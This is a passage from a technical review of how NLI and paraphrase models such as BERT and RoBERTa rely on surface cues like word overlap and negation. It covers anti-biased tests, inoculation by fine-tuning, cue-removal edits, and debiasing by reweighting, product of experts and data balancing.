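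The same problem affects ANLI, an NLI dataset for which people wrote pairs to fool a model that responded live. The target was BERT-large in the first round and RoBERTa-large in the next two. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned many models on SNLI and MNLI and found that most scored around chance on the later rounds, while RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. Those rounds were hard for nearly every model, but RoBERTa-large's score makes it look worse relative to the others than it is.

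This objection does not apply to HANS or the mirrored argument test, because their items were chosen by the cue and not by BERT's answers. Gururangan and colleagues' "hard" part of SNLI is an intermediate case. It consists of items that a model got wrong, but that model saw only the hypothesis and so could only have been using cues. Phang and colleagues suggest that their weakest filtering models similarly relied on simple heuristics. Filtering with them probably left many counterexamples to those heuristics, which would explain why other weak models then scored below chance.

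### Whether the training data settled the rule

The argument also assumes that a model could have learned the intended rule from its training data. If two rules fit the data equally well, the model has no basis for choosing the one its trainers meant. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness for tasks made up of several small steps. The training data are fair if they show every step with every input it can receive, so that a program that merely memorised the result of each step could solve the whole task.

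Their simplest example uses sentences of the form "if A, then B", which are false only when A is true and B is false. The second part may contain "not", which reverses a truth value. These four training sentences are enough:

| Training sentence | Value of the second part | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| if true, then false | false | false |
| if true, then not false | true | true |
| if false, then not true | false | true |
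| if false, then true | true | true |

The table shows "not" with both truth values and "if" with all four combinations. A learner that knows the result of each step can therefore work out new sentences such as "if true, then not true", which is false. Without the third row, the data would never show what "not true" means. Because of that gap, a learner could conclude that anything with "not" before it is true, which fits the other three rows, and would then wrongly call the new sentence true.

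MNLI is far from fair in this strict sense, since it gives only one label for each pair and nobody has listed the steps of ordinary inference. But it does contain some evidence against the overlap heuristics, including the 128 counterexamples that a negation rule cannot explain. McCoy and colleagues found another sign of this when they trained older networks on MNLI. The network that also received each sentence's grammatical structure did better than the others on the subsequence and constituent pairs, though it still did badly.

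Unfair training data would explain why BERT learned the shortcut, but it would not show that BERT avoided it. People often conclude from the same accuracy drop both that BERT relied on the shortcut and that it is unable to learn the intended rule. The objection about unfair data works only against the second, stronger conclusion, which is about what BERT can learn rather than what it relied on.

Training on fair data does not always make a network generalise, either. Geiger and colleagues built a fair NLI dataset from artificial sentences with words like "every", "some" and "not", and during training they gave the networks the result of every intermediate step. Standard networks of the time still failed to generalise. Only networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis piece by piece did well, and even they made mistakes. The experiment did not include BERT.

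### Missing knowledge

A model may also fail because it lacks some knowledge that the new items require. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT's pretrained vectors may lack some of the grammatical information it needs, or they may contain this information while MNLI has too few examples that show how it matters for inference. If the second explanation is right, adding a few examples of one construction to the training data should also improve BERT's answers on others.

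Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", a hypothesis that does not follow from the original. Adding 1,215 such pairs to MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that were not in the new pairs, from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. BERT must already have encoded most of the grammar needed for these constructions, since a thousand pairs about something else could hardly have taught it. As a control, the researchers added pairs with the words in random order and random labels, which did not help.

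Passives were different, because BERT got only 13% of the non-entailed ones right after the same training. It may have lacked the knowledge to handle them. But the 100 ordinary runs averaged 1% on these passives, so BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. Random guessing would have scored much higher. BERT probably both lacked the knowledge and relied on overlap instead.

### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, offer a general way to separate gaps in the training data from weaknesses in a model. They take a model that has already been through ordinary training and train it a little more on a small number of examples from the new test, keeping the rest for testing. They then measure accuracy on both tests again. There are three main outcomes:

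- The accuracy drop disappears and the original score stays high. The model could handle the new items, and its first training set lacked examples of them.
- Neither score changes much. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix.
- The original score falls, whatever happens on the new test. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they contain different cues.

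They tried this on two NLI networks and two reading comprehension networks, all older than BERT. The stress tests in the table are for NLI. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading comprehension test from 2017 that adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

| New test | Effect on the drop | Effect on the original score |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples remove over 90% of it | stays high |
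| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples remove over 90% of it | stays high |
| Spelling errors | little change | little change |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | little change | little change |
| Reasoning about numbers | 100 examples remove all of it | falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 400 examples remove about 60% of it | falls |

The first two rows are evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation. A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI, too few to teach a network much about negation. More likely, the network could already judge the sentences but gave too much weight to the added words. The network with misspelled input did not recover in the same way, even when Liu and colleagues gave it access to individual letters.

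However, every example in the first two tests ends with the same phrase. A network could learn to ignore that phrase and keep relying on "not" everywhere else. This probably happened in a similar way with Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last and a network can learn to skip it. Three simple rules are enough to score over 80% on the test of numbers. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The extra training taught the networks new shortcuts, which then lowered their accuracy on MNLI.

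Rozen and colleagues repeated the procedure on BERT and showed that the first outcome can be misleading. With 10,000 extra examples, BERT seemed to learn to compare numbers. When they then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on new sentences with numbers in that range but scored below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it mostly memorised which of two particular numbers was larger. On the sentences about giving and lending, BERT handled new verbs well, but after training on simple sentences it did worse on complicated ones. McCoy and colleagues' retrained BERT had similar trouble with the HANS templates withheld from its training.

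Models more recent than those in the 2019 experiments can also gain accuracy on one test while losing it on another. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports on RoBERTa-large models that judge statements about tables of facts. Training them on 100 to 300 edited examples raised their accuracy on the edited test and lowered it on the original tests.

Inoculation is therefore most informative when the extra training examples and the new test items share only the problem under study. It also needs a mix of labels, because if every new item is a contradiction, as in one of the stress tests that Liu and colleagues left out, the model can learn to always answer "contradiction".

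### When the score does not fall

A model that uses the intended rule should keep its score on an anti-biased test, but a model can also keep its score in other ways. It may use a cue that the test left in place. HANS, for example, cannot detect BERT's tendency to reject entailed hypotheses that share few words with the premise. After extra training, BERT can pass a test of numbers by memorising pairs of numbers. A model may also rely on the tested cue without getting any answers wrong, as the log-odds classifier did when its real feature was right 95% of the time.

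*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same thing. Some tests use ordinary text and others use specially written puzzles, and the two kinds rank systems differently. A system that does well on the puzzles therefore hasn't necessarily solved coreference in general, and we can't assume a test measures an ability just because its makers designed it to.

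A good score on an anti-biased test rules out heavy reliance on the cue it targets, for items like those in the test. Good scores on tests of several different cues would be better evidence, especially if different people had written the items.

### The danger of overstating failures

Bowman's main concern is the opposite mistake, which he calls underclaiming. Researchers find a real weakness in one model, and others then cite it as a weakness of language models in general. His clearest example is Adversarial SQuAD. Papers from 2020 cited the 2017 results as evidence about current systems, although models had improved a great deal in between (the scores are F1):

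| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | First adversarial version | Second adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first adversarial version, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31 in two years. Some lag between a model's release and its analysis is normal, because careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader who compares such papers with announcements of new systems will be comparing the weaknesses of older models with the strengths of newer ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

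Some of the overstatement comes from careless citation. In a 2020 paper, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but notes that it can't be used to predict scores on text-only tasks. He quotes Utama and colleagues, who cited the paper that year as if Bender and Koller had found that fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns. Utama and colleagues' own experiment with planted numbers is much better evidence for that claim.

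Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to listen to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased against some group of people. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems. He therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

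These failures should still be taken seriously. Bowman himself credits Niven and Kao, and McCoy and colleagues, with correcting overly optimistic claims, and he warns that hype can lead people to use unreliable systems where mistakes do serious harm. In the table above, XLNet still lost 20 points to one misleading sentence. BERT's weaknesses also still matter to the many people who use it.

By Bowman's rule, a fair report of the HANS result would state that BERT-base, a 2018 model fine-tuned on MNLI, usually predicted "entailment" when the hypothesis reused the premise's words. It would also state that much stronger models now exist, and that McCoy and colleagues designed the test to expose this heuristic but did not select items that BERT got wrong. With these details, the result is still important but no longer seems to apply to all language models.

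### Editing the cue out of the input

An accuracy drop is the difference between a model's accuracy on two different sets of items. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published a method that compares a model's answers on the same item with and without the cue. They first gave GPT-4o MNLI pairs without their labels, and it proposed 625 candidate surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a pair contains it. After removing faulty programs and near-duplicates, they kept ten patterns that were clearly associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

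They then had GPT-4o rewrite pairs that contained each cue, removing it but keeping the correct label. To invent an example, "The shop did not open" could become "The shop stayed closed". The short program checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still held. For each pair, they measured

Δp = p(cue's label | edited pair) − p(cue's label | original pair),

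where p is the probability from the fine-tuned model. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change was statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model.

| Cue | Label | Pairs | Average change for BERT | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
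| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | both |
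| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "All" or "no" words in both sentences, with a negative one in only one of them | contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
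| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

Most of the nine cues are related to others in the set. Three are versions of word overlap, five involve negation or words like "never", and one is about length.

Comparing a model's answers on original and edited pairs gives stronger evidence of reliance than an accuracy drop does, because each pair serves as its own control. The edit preserves the topic, most of the wording and the correct label, so a model that used the intended rule should give the same answer. Comparing probabilities can also reveal a cue that lowers the model's confidence without changing any answers.

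Before making the edits, Ravuru and Srivastava checked how often each model gave the cue's label to counterexamples in the training data, compared with pairs that lacked the cue. This is close to what an ordinary anti-biased test measures. All ten cues passed this check for both models, but the edits confirmed only six of them for RoBERTa. The other four may occur in pairs that RoBERTa tends to misclassify for some other reason.

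Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on film reviews, using BERT and the SST-2 and IMDb datasets. The cues were words strongly associated with a label, such as "superb" and "terrible". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDb had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing the words changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the task is about.

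A model that only counted words of praise and complaint would also pass this test. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review favourable will often add another word of praise, and a long review contains many others anyway. The experiment shows that BERT did not depend on these particular words, but it leaves open whether BERT read the reviews as a person would. The experiment also used only one training run for each dataset.

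None of the NLI edits changes only the cue. To remove word overlap, for example, GPT-4o has to reword the hypothesis, which may make the entailment harder to see. When a pair contained several of the cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure in the table is an upper limit on what that cue contributes. In a similar experiment on toxic comments, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 24 points when edits removed interjections along with other cues, but the effect was no longer significant when they removed interjections alone.

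Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If all five count as real changes, even a perfect model would lower its probability by up to 10 points on average, which is larger than four of BERT's nine effects. The three cues that only BERT used are the best evidence against this explanation. Both models received the same edited pairs, so label changes should have affected RoBERTa too, but its probabilities moved by less than 3 points.

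The evidence that a model did not use a cue is weaker. The one cue that BERT seemed to ignore had an average effect of −7.4 points, almost the same as negation. The test did not detect this effect largely because only 27 edited pairs were available, compared with 421 for negation. It had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava think BERT probably did ignore this cue, but their data are also consistent with BERT using it.

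The method can also find only cues that a short program can recognise, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers could instead look inside an NLI model to identify shortcuts that nobody had thought of and measure how much the model uses them as it answers. Eshuijs and colleagues did the measuring when they traced actors' names through GPT-2, but they knew what to look for because they had planted the names themselves.

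## Counterexamples and reweighting in training

BERT trained only on MNLI, without pretraining, scores 49.9% on HANS, about the same as always answering "entailment". Pretrained BERT-base scores 62.5%. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) attributes this difference to a small number of counterexamples in MNLI's training data. Pretraining helps BERT generalise from these few pairs, but it does not seem to help with patterns missing from the training data.

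### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailments in MNLI whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because the two teams matched words differently. Tu's team deleted MNLI's non-entailments in order of word overlap, starting with the highest, and the models' HANS scores fell as it deleted more. After it had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, the models had probably also been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

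BERT learns more slowly from high-overlap non-entailments than from other training pairs, and its loss on them took more than 15 passes through the training data to approach zero. Its accuracy on MNLI's development set stopped improving after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore miss part of the improvement on HANS.

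Pretraining did not help on PAWS, where BERT-base scored 36.1% and the same model without pretraining scored 40.6%. QQP contains only 247 counterexamples like the pairs in PAWS, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average about 21 words, compared with 9 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex.

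Training on several datasets helped BERT learn more from the few counterexamples. Adding MNLI, SNLI and HANS to the training data raised its score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Tu and colleagues then deleted 228 counterexamples from QQP, about one pair in 1,600, and the score fell to 38.2%. Deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI lowered the score little more than deleting random pairs did, so the additional datasets seem to have helped mainly by making QQP's own counterexamples more useful. Even 45.9% is poor, because a model that always answered "different" would get 69%.

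### Training without counterexamples

Reif and Schwartz went further and removed every counterexample they could identify, whatever the cue. They used RoBERTa-base to divide the training and test items of four datasets into biased and anti-biased ones, and did this in three ways:

- They recorded the probability that the model gave to each item's correct label after every pass through the training data. The items with the lowest average counted as anti-biased. This method is known as dataset cartography.
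- They did the same with a model that saw only part of the input, which was the hypothesis in NLI and the first question in QQP.
- They grouped the training items into ten clusters with similar summary vectors, and put each test item in the cluster of the training item nearest to it. Items counted as anti-biased if their label was not the most common one in their cluster.

In one experiment, RoBERTa-large was trained on the biased part of the training data and tested on the anti-biased part of the test data. The biased part made up 79% of MNLI and 82% of QQP.

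| Test items | MNLI, all training data | MNLI, biased part only | QQP, all training data | QQP, biased part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 90.4% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| Anti-biased by cartography | 59.9% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| Anti-biased by partial input | 79.7% | 68.2% | 78.6% | 60.3% |
| Anti-biased by cluster | 71.9% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 31.3% |

The smaller amount of training data does not explain these losses. With a random selection of the same size, RoBERTa-large scored 71.9% on the cluster-based test for MNLI and 71.8% on the one for QQP. Wrong test labels cannot explain the losses either, since both columns for a dataset use the same test items. Wrong labels may explain why accuracy on the cartography items was only about 60% even with all the training data, because mislabelled items are hard to learn.

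The clusters produced the largest losses, probably because removing the minority labels leaves every item in a cluster with the same label. A model could then fit the training data perfectly by learning which label belongs to which cluster, and it would score 0% on the anti-biased items. RoBERTa-large did better than that, so it had learned something more general, but its 31.3% on QQP was well below the 50% expected from guessing.

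The same training lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS from 56.5% to 2.9%, while its accuracy on the entailments stayed at 99.8%. Training on the random selection of data gave 55.7% on the non-entailments. Reif and Schwartz gave the clustering program no information about word overlap, but it evidently removed most of the examples that keep RoBERTa from relying on overlap. Accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS fell from 17.7% to 4.9%.

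When 20% of the counterexamples were restored to the training data, RoBERTa-large regained about half of what it had lost on the cluster-based tests. For MNLI, that 20% is roughly 16,500 pairs, or 4% of the original training set. Restoring more helped much less, and even with 70% restored, the model still did worse than one trained on the full set.

Reif and Schwartz propose these splits as a way to test training methods. A method that works only when the training data have plenty of counterexamples will fail on these splits. The test may seem unfair, since the training data fit a shortcut as well as they fit the intended rule. Reif and Schwartz reply that the biased items still contain information about the features that matter, and that researchers could leave a few counterexamples in the training data.

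### Giving counterexamples more weight

Most datasets contain some counterexamples, and the simplest way to give them more influence is to repeat them. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) added to MNLI between 500 and 50,000 copies of counterexamples to two cues, word overlap and contradiction words like "not". This made their networks, which were simpler than BERT, only slightly less biased. Adding newly generated pairs can reduce bias more, as McCoy and colleagues showed with HANS, but a model may learn the templates used to generate the pairs instead of the rule.

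*Reweighting* changes the loss instead of the data. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a *biased model*, a simple classifier that sees only the cue. They then train the main model, multiplying each example's loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability the biased model gives to the correct label.

In the ten invented pairs from the first section, the shortcut based on "not" is right eight times, so a biased model would give the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.8. Each of the eight pairs that fit the shortcut then gets a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each of the two counterexamples gets a weight of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The two groups have the same total weight (8 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.8), so "not" no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

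A second method, *product of experts*, combines the two models during training. If p and b are now the probabilities that the main model and the biased model give to each label, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

The program multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to 1. It computes the loss from p̂ but adjusts only the main model, which it uses alone at test time. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) presents the same method, developed independently.

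Suppose the main model ignores the cue and gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.5 on all ten pairs. The combined prediction is then 0.8. If the main model learns the cue too and gives 0.8, the combined prediction becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. As before, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability of its correct label. The table shows the total effect of the pairs that strengthen the cue and of those that weaken it.

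| Training method | Main model's probability for the shortcut's answer | Eight pairs that fit the shortcut | Two counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Product of experts | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Product of experts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training strengthens the main model's reliance on the cue until the model gives the answer the cue suggests a probability of 0.8. With product of experts, the effects of the counterexamples and the other pairs on training already cancel out at 0.5. If the main model has learned the cue anyway, the counterexamples have the larger effect, and training weakens the model's reliance on the cue.

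The justification for multiplying comes from probability theory. If the cue and the rest of the example are independent once we know the label y, then

p(y | example) ∝ p(y | rest of example) × p(y | cue) / p(y).

The biased model supplies p(y | cue), so the main model is left to learn p(y | rest of example). When the labels are equally common, the label prior p(y) makes no difference.

Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They put a number at the start of each MNLI hypothesis that usually matched the label, and a marker at the end that showed whether the number was reliable or random. The biased model received only the number, so it relied on random numbers too. The main model was meant to ignore the number but learned to offset the biased model's error. On pairs with random numbers, it gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the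 33% expected if it had ignored the number.

To fix this, they multiplied log b by a learned factor, so that the main model could adjust the biased model's weight on each example. The factor fell to zero on pairs with random numbers, and accuracy on a neutralised test rose from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on uninformative numbers. On other datasets, however, the factor sometimes fell to nearly zero on all examples, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

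Reweighting has a different weakness, which is that it has little effect when all examples get similar weights. In another experiment, the number matched the label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every pair, so the weights were almost equal. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

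### Gains and costs

For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave the biased model features such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. Reweighting raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Product of experts reached 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MNLI.

He and colleagues compared several biased models. The table shows BERT's accuracy on MNLI and its F1 scores on the HANS non-entailments.

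| Training | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| Product, biased model sees overlap and negation | 81.7% | 70.9% | 41.2% | 61.0% |
| Product, biased model sees only the hypothesis | 84.3% | 79.8% | 23.7% | 40.8% |
| Deleting pairs that the overlap and negation model gets right | 51.7% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 67.3% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because always answering "non-entailment" gives an F1 score of 67% on the non-entailments, and this model's F1 on the entailments was only 5% to 10%. Training only on pairs that contradict the biased model had taught BERT the opposite shortcut. Product of experts raised F1 on both labels, so it improved BERT's ability to tell entailments from non-entailments.

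This improvement may not have come from removing the overlap cue. The best result on lexical overlap came from using a biased model that sees only the hypothesis and so cannot detect overlap. He and colleagues also trained BERT for eight passes with product of experts but only four without it. Tu and colleagues later found that BERT's HANS score keeps rising over roughly that range of ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the extra passes.

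Both methods require knowing the cue in advance. Utama and colleagues avoided this by using a BERT trained for only three passes over 2,000 MNLI examples as the biased model. Their experiment with planted numbers had shown that BERT relies heavily on easy cues at this stage. They call the method *self-debiasing*. They also tried *confidence regularisation*, which trains the main model to match the probabilities of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, with those probabilities softened on examples that the biased model confidently gets right.

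| Method | MNLI, known cue | HANS, known cue | MNLI, self-debiasing | HANS, self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 82.9% | 67.9% | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.5% | 69.1% | 83.9% | 67.7% |

Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS. Self-debiasing raised HANS accuracy nearly as much as methods designed for word overlap did, but it lowered MNLI accuracy more when used with the first two methods. This is probably because the early BERT gets many examples right without relying on shortcuts, and training then gives them too little weight. Gains on FEVER-Symmetric were smaller, at two to three points.

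To limit the accuracy lost to debiasing, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the biased model's influence during training. With a modest reduction, MNLI accuracy partly recovered and most of the gains on HANS remained. But when they reduced the influence to zero by the end of training on QQP, BERT's scores on PAWS fell back to their level without debiasing, so a model can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

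Their largest gain was on PAWS, where self-debiasing with reweighting raised F1 on the non-paraphrases from 17.6% to 69.9%. F1 on the paraphrases fell from 48.7% to 43.7%. If 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, as in the Quora test described earlier, these scores imply roughly the following accuracies:

| Training | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 10% | 53% |
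| Self-debiasing with reweighting | 49% | 66% | 57% |

Guessing would average 50%. BERT had mostly stopped answering "paraphrase" by default, but it was only slightly better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Its F1 on paraphrases in the ordinary task also fell from 87.9% to 75.7%. A smaller accuracy drop can therefore mean that a model has changed its default answer, so researchers should report accuracy on each label.

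### Why reweighting needs counterexamples

Reif and Schwartz applied two such methods to RoBERTa-large after using their clusters to remove the counterexamples. One was self-debiasing with reweighting, and the other kept only the third of the training data on which the model's confidence varied most during training.

| Training data and method | MNLI, anti-biased | QQP, anti-biased |
|---|---|---|
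| Biased part, ordinary training | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Biased part, self-debiasing | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Biased part, most variable third | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| All data, ordinary training | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The gains are no larger than the variation between runs. This is unsurprising for reweighting, which changes how much each example counts but adds no new examples. A cue that fits all the training examples still fits all of them however they are weighted.

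Product of experts has the same limit. As He and colleagues show, an example has no effect on the main model when the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1. They confirmed this by adding a label's name to SNLI hypotheses. When the added label was correct in most but not all of the training examples, accuracy fell by about 5 points with product of experts and about 20 with ordinary training. When it was correct in every training example, both methods did no better than guessing on a test with random labels added.

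Even without a cue to rely on, a model may be unable to learn the intended rule. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small tasks with planted cues and measured how often BERT's predictions agreed with the cue, where 50% means no reliance. In a task that involved deciding which of two lists starts with the larger number, reweighting reduced agreement with the cue from 89% to 50%, and accuracy on a test without the cue rose from 87% to 96%.

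In a harder task, BERT had to decide whether the sum of the first five numbers in either list was divisible by 7, 11 or 13. Reweighting again removed BERT's reliance on the targeted cue, lowering it from 98% to 50%, but accuracy stayed at 50%. The same happened in a task that required common sense to work out what a pronoun referred to. When the data contained a second cue that the debiasing did not target, BERT usually relied on that cue more than before.

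### What remains of the cue

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, by Mendelson and Belinkov, looked for the cue in BERT's summary vectors by training a simple classifier to tell from the vector whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. It reported minimum description length, described earlier, as a compression ratio, which is higher when the cue is easier to extract.

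The ratio was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, and higher after debiasing. It reached 4.8 with a method closely related to reweighting that used a very small BERT as the biased model, while accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. The results for the subsequence cue were similar.

This does not show that the debiased models relied more on overlap, since, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, a model may not use everything a classifier can find in its vectors. A model may even need to recognise high-overlap pairs in order to treat them more carefully. Product of experts could also encourage a model to represent a cue so that it can correct for the biased model's errors, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with random numbers. But the result does rule out that debiasing works by deleting the cue from the network.

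In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested whether a model's predictions remain biased after balancing its training data. They weighted the training examples so that each of several thousand words would be about equally common under every label. The weights reduced the imbalance in SNLI, QQP and QNLI, another GLUE dataset. In QQP, the average difference between a word's label shares and the shares in the whole dataset fell from 15.4 percentage points to 4.7. In MNLI, where the imbalance was already small, the weights increased it.

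They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the weighted data. For the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, they compared its accuracy on test items with the word's usual label and on items with another label. If the model had not learned the associations, its errors should be spread evenly over the two groups. On SNLI, the probability of seeing such an uneven spread by chance was below 10⁻²² with ordinary training and still below 10⁻¹³ with the weighted data. On QQP, the probability rose from below 10⁻¹⁶ to at most about 10⁻⁵. The evidence of bias disappeared only on QNLI, where it was already weak with ordinary training.

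These probabilities show that the errors were still uneven, but not how uneven they were. Serrano and colleagues also note that items with unusual labels may be of lower quality. For example, SNLI's captions rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so a hypothesis containing the word "favorite" is normally neutral, and an item with any other label may be doubtful. The model could therefore do worse on such items even if it doesn't rely on the word.

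One reason weighting might fail is that it does not add variety. "Nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training data and in only 13 pairs with other labels. To balance this word alone across SNLI's three labels, each of the 13 pairs would need about 360 times the weight of a contradiction, and a large network could memorise them.

The second reason is that balancing single words across labels can unbalance combinations of words. Serrano and colleagues tested 200 random two-word phrases from each dataset and found that the weights had made them more predictive of the label. In SNLI, the average difference between a phrase's label shares and the overall shares rose from 5.9 to 12.2 percentage points. A network could therefore have learned to predict labels from phrases even though the weights had balanced the single words.

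### Whether a dataset can be balanced

Schwartz and Stanovsky predicted this difficulty in 2022. They argued that too little balancing leaves predictive combinations of words, while too much leaves nothing to learn. They asked whether any amount in between would remove the cues but preserve the task, and whether a program could find it.

Their example of too much balance is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the label is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Making the pair uninformative as well would require adding examples in which the same two inputs have the opposite label, which would leave a model that saw only those inputs with nothing to learn from.

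This argument against perfect balance is sound, because balancing every combination of words up to a whole text would mean giving identical texts different labels. But few datasets come close to perfect balance, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing removes some cues and can improve generalisation. Tu and colleagues' experiments support this, since a few hundred counterexamples made a measurable difference even though the cue still predicted the label well.

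Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset makers filter out examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the rest. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense filtered this way, rose from 47% to 93%, and scores on the similar WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90%. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's view, the larger models succeed by finding subtler cues. But a model with more common sense would also score higher, so the scores alone cannot confirm this.

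They object that full balance would also remove the default assumptions they consider worth learning. Someone who asks who the US president is, without mentioning a year or a television series, wants to know who holds the office now. A dataset that paired the question equally often with every possible answer would teach a model not to assume this.

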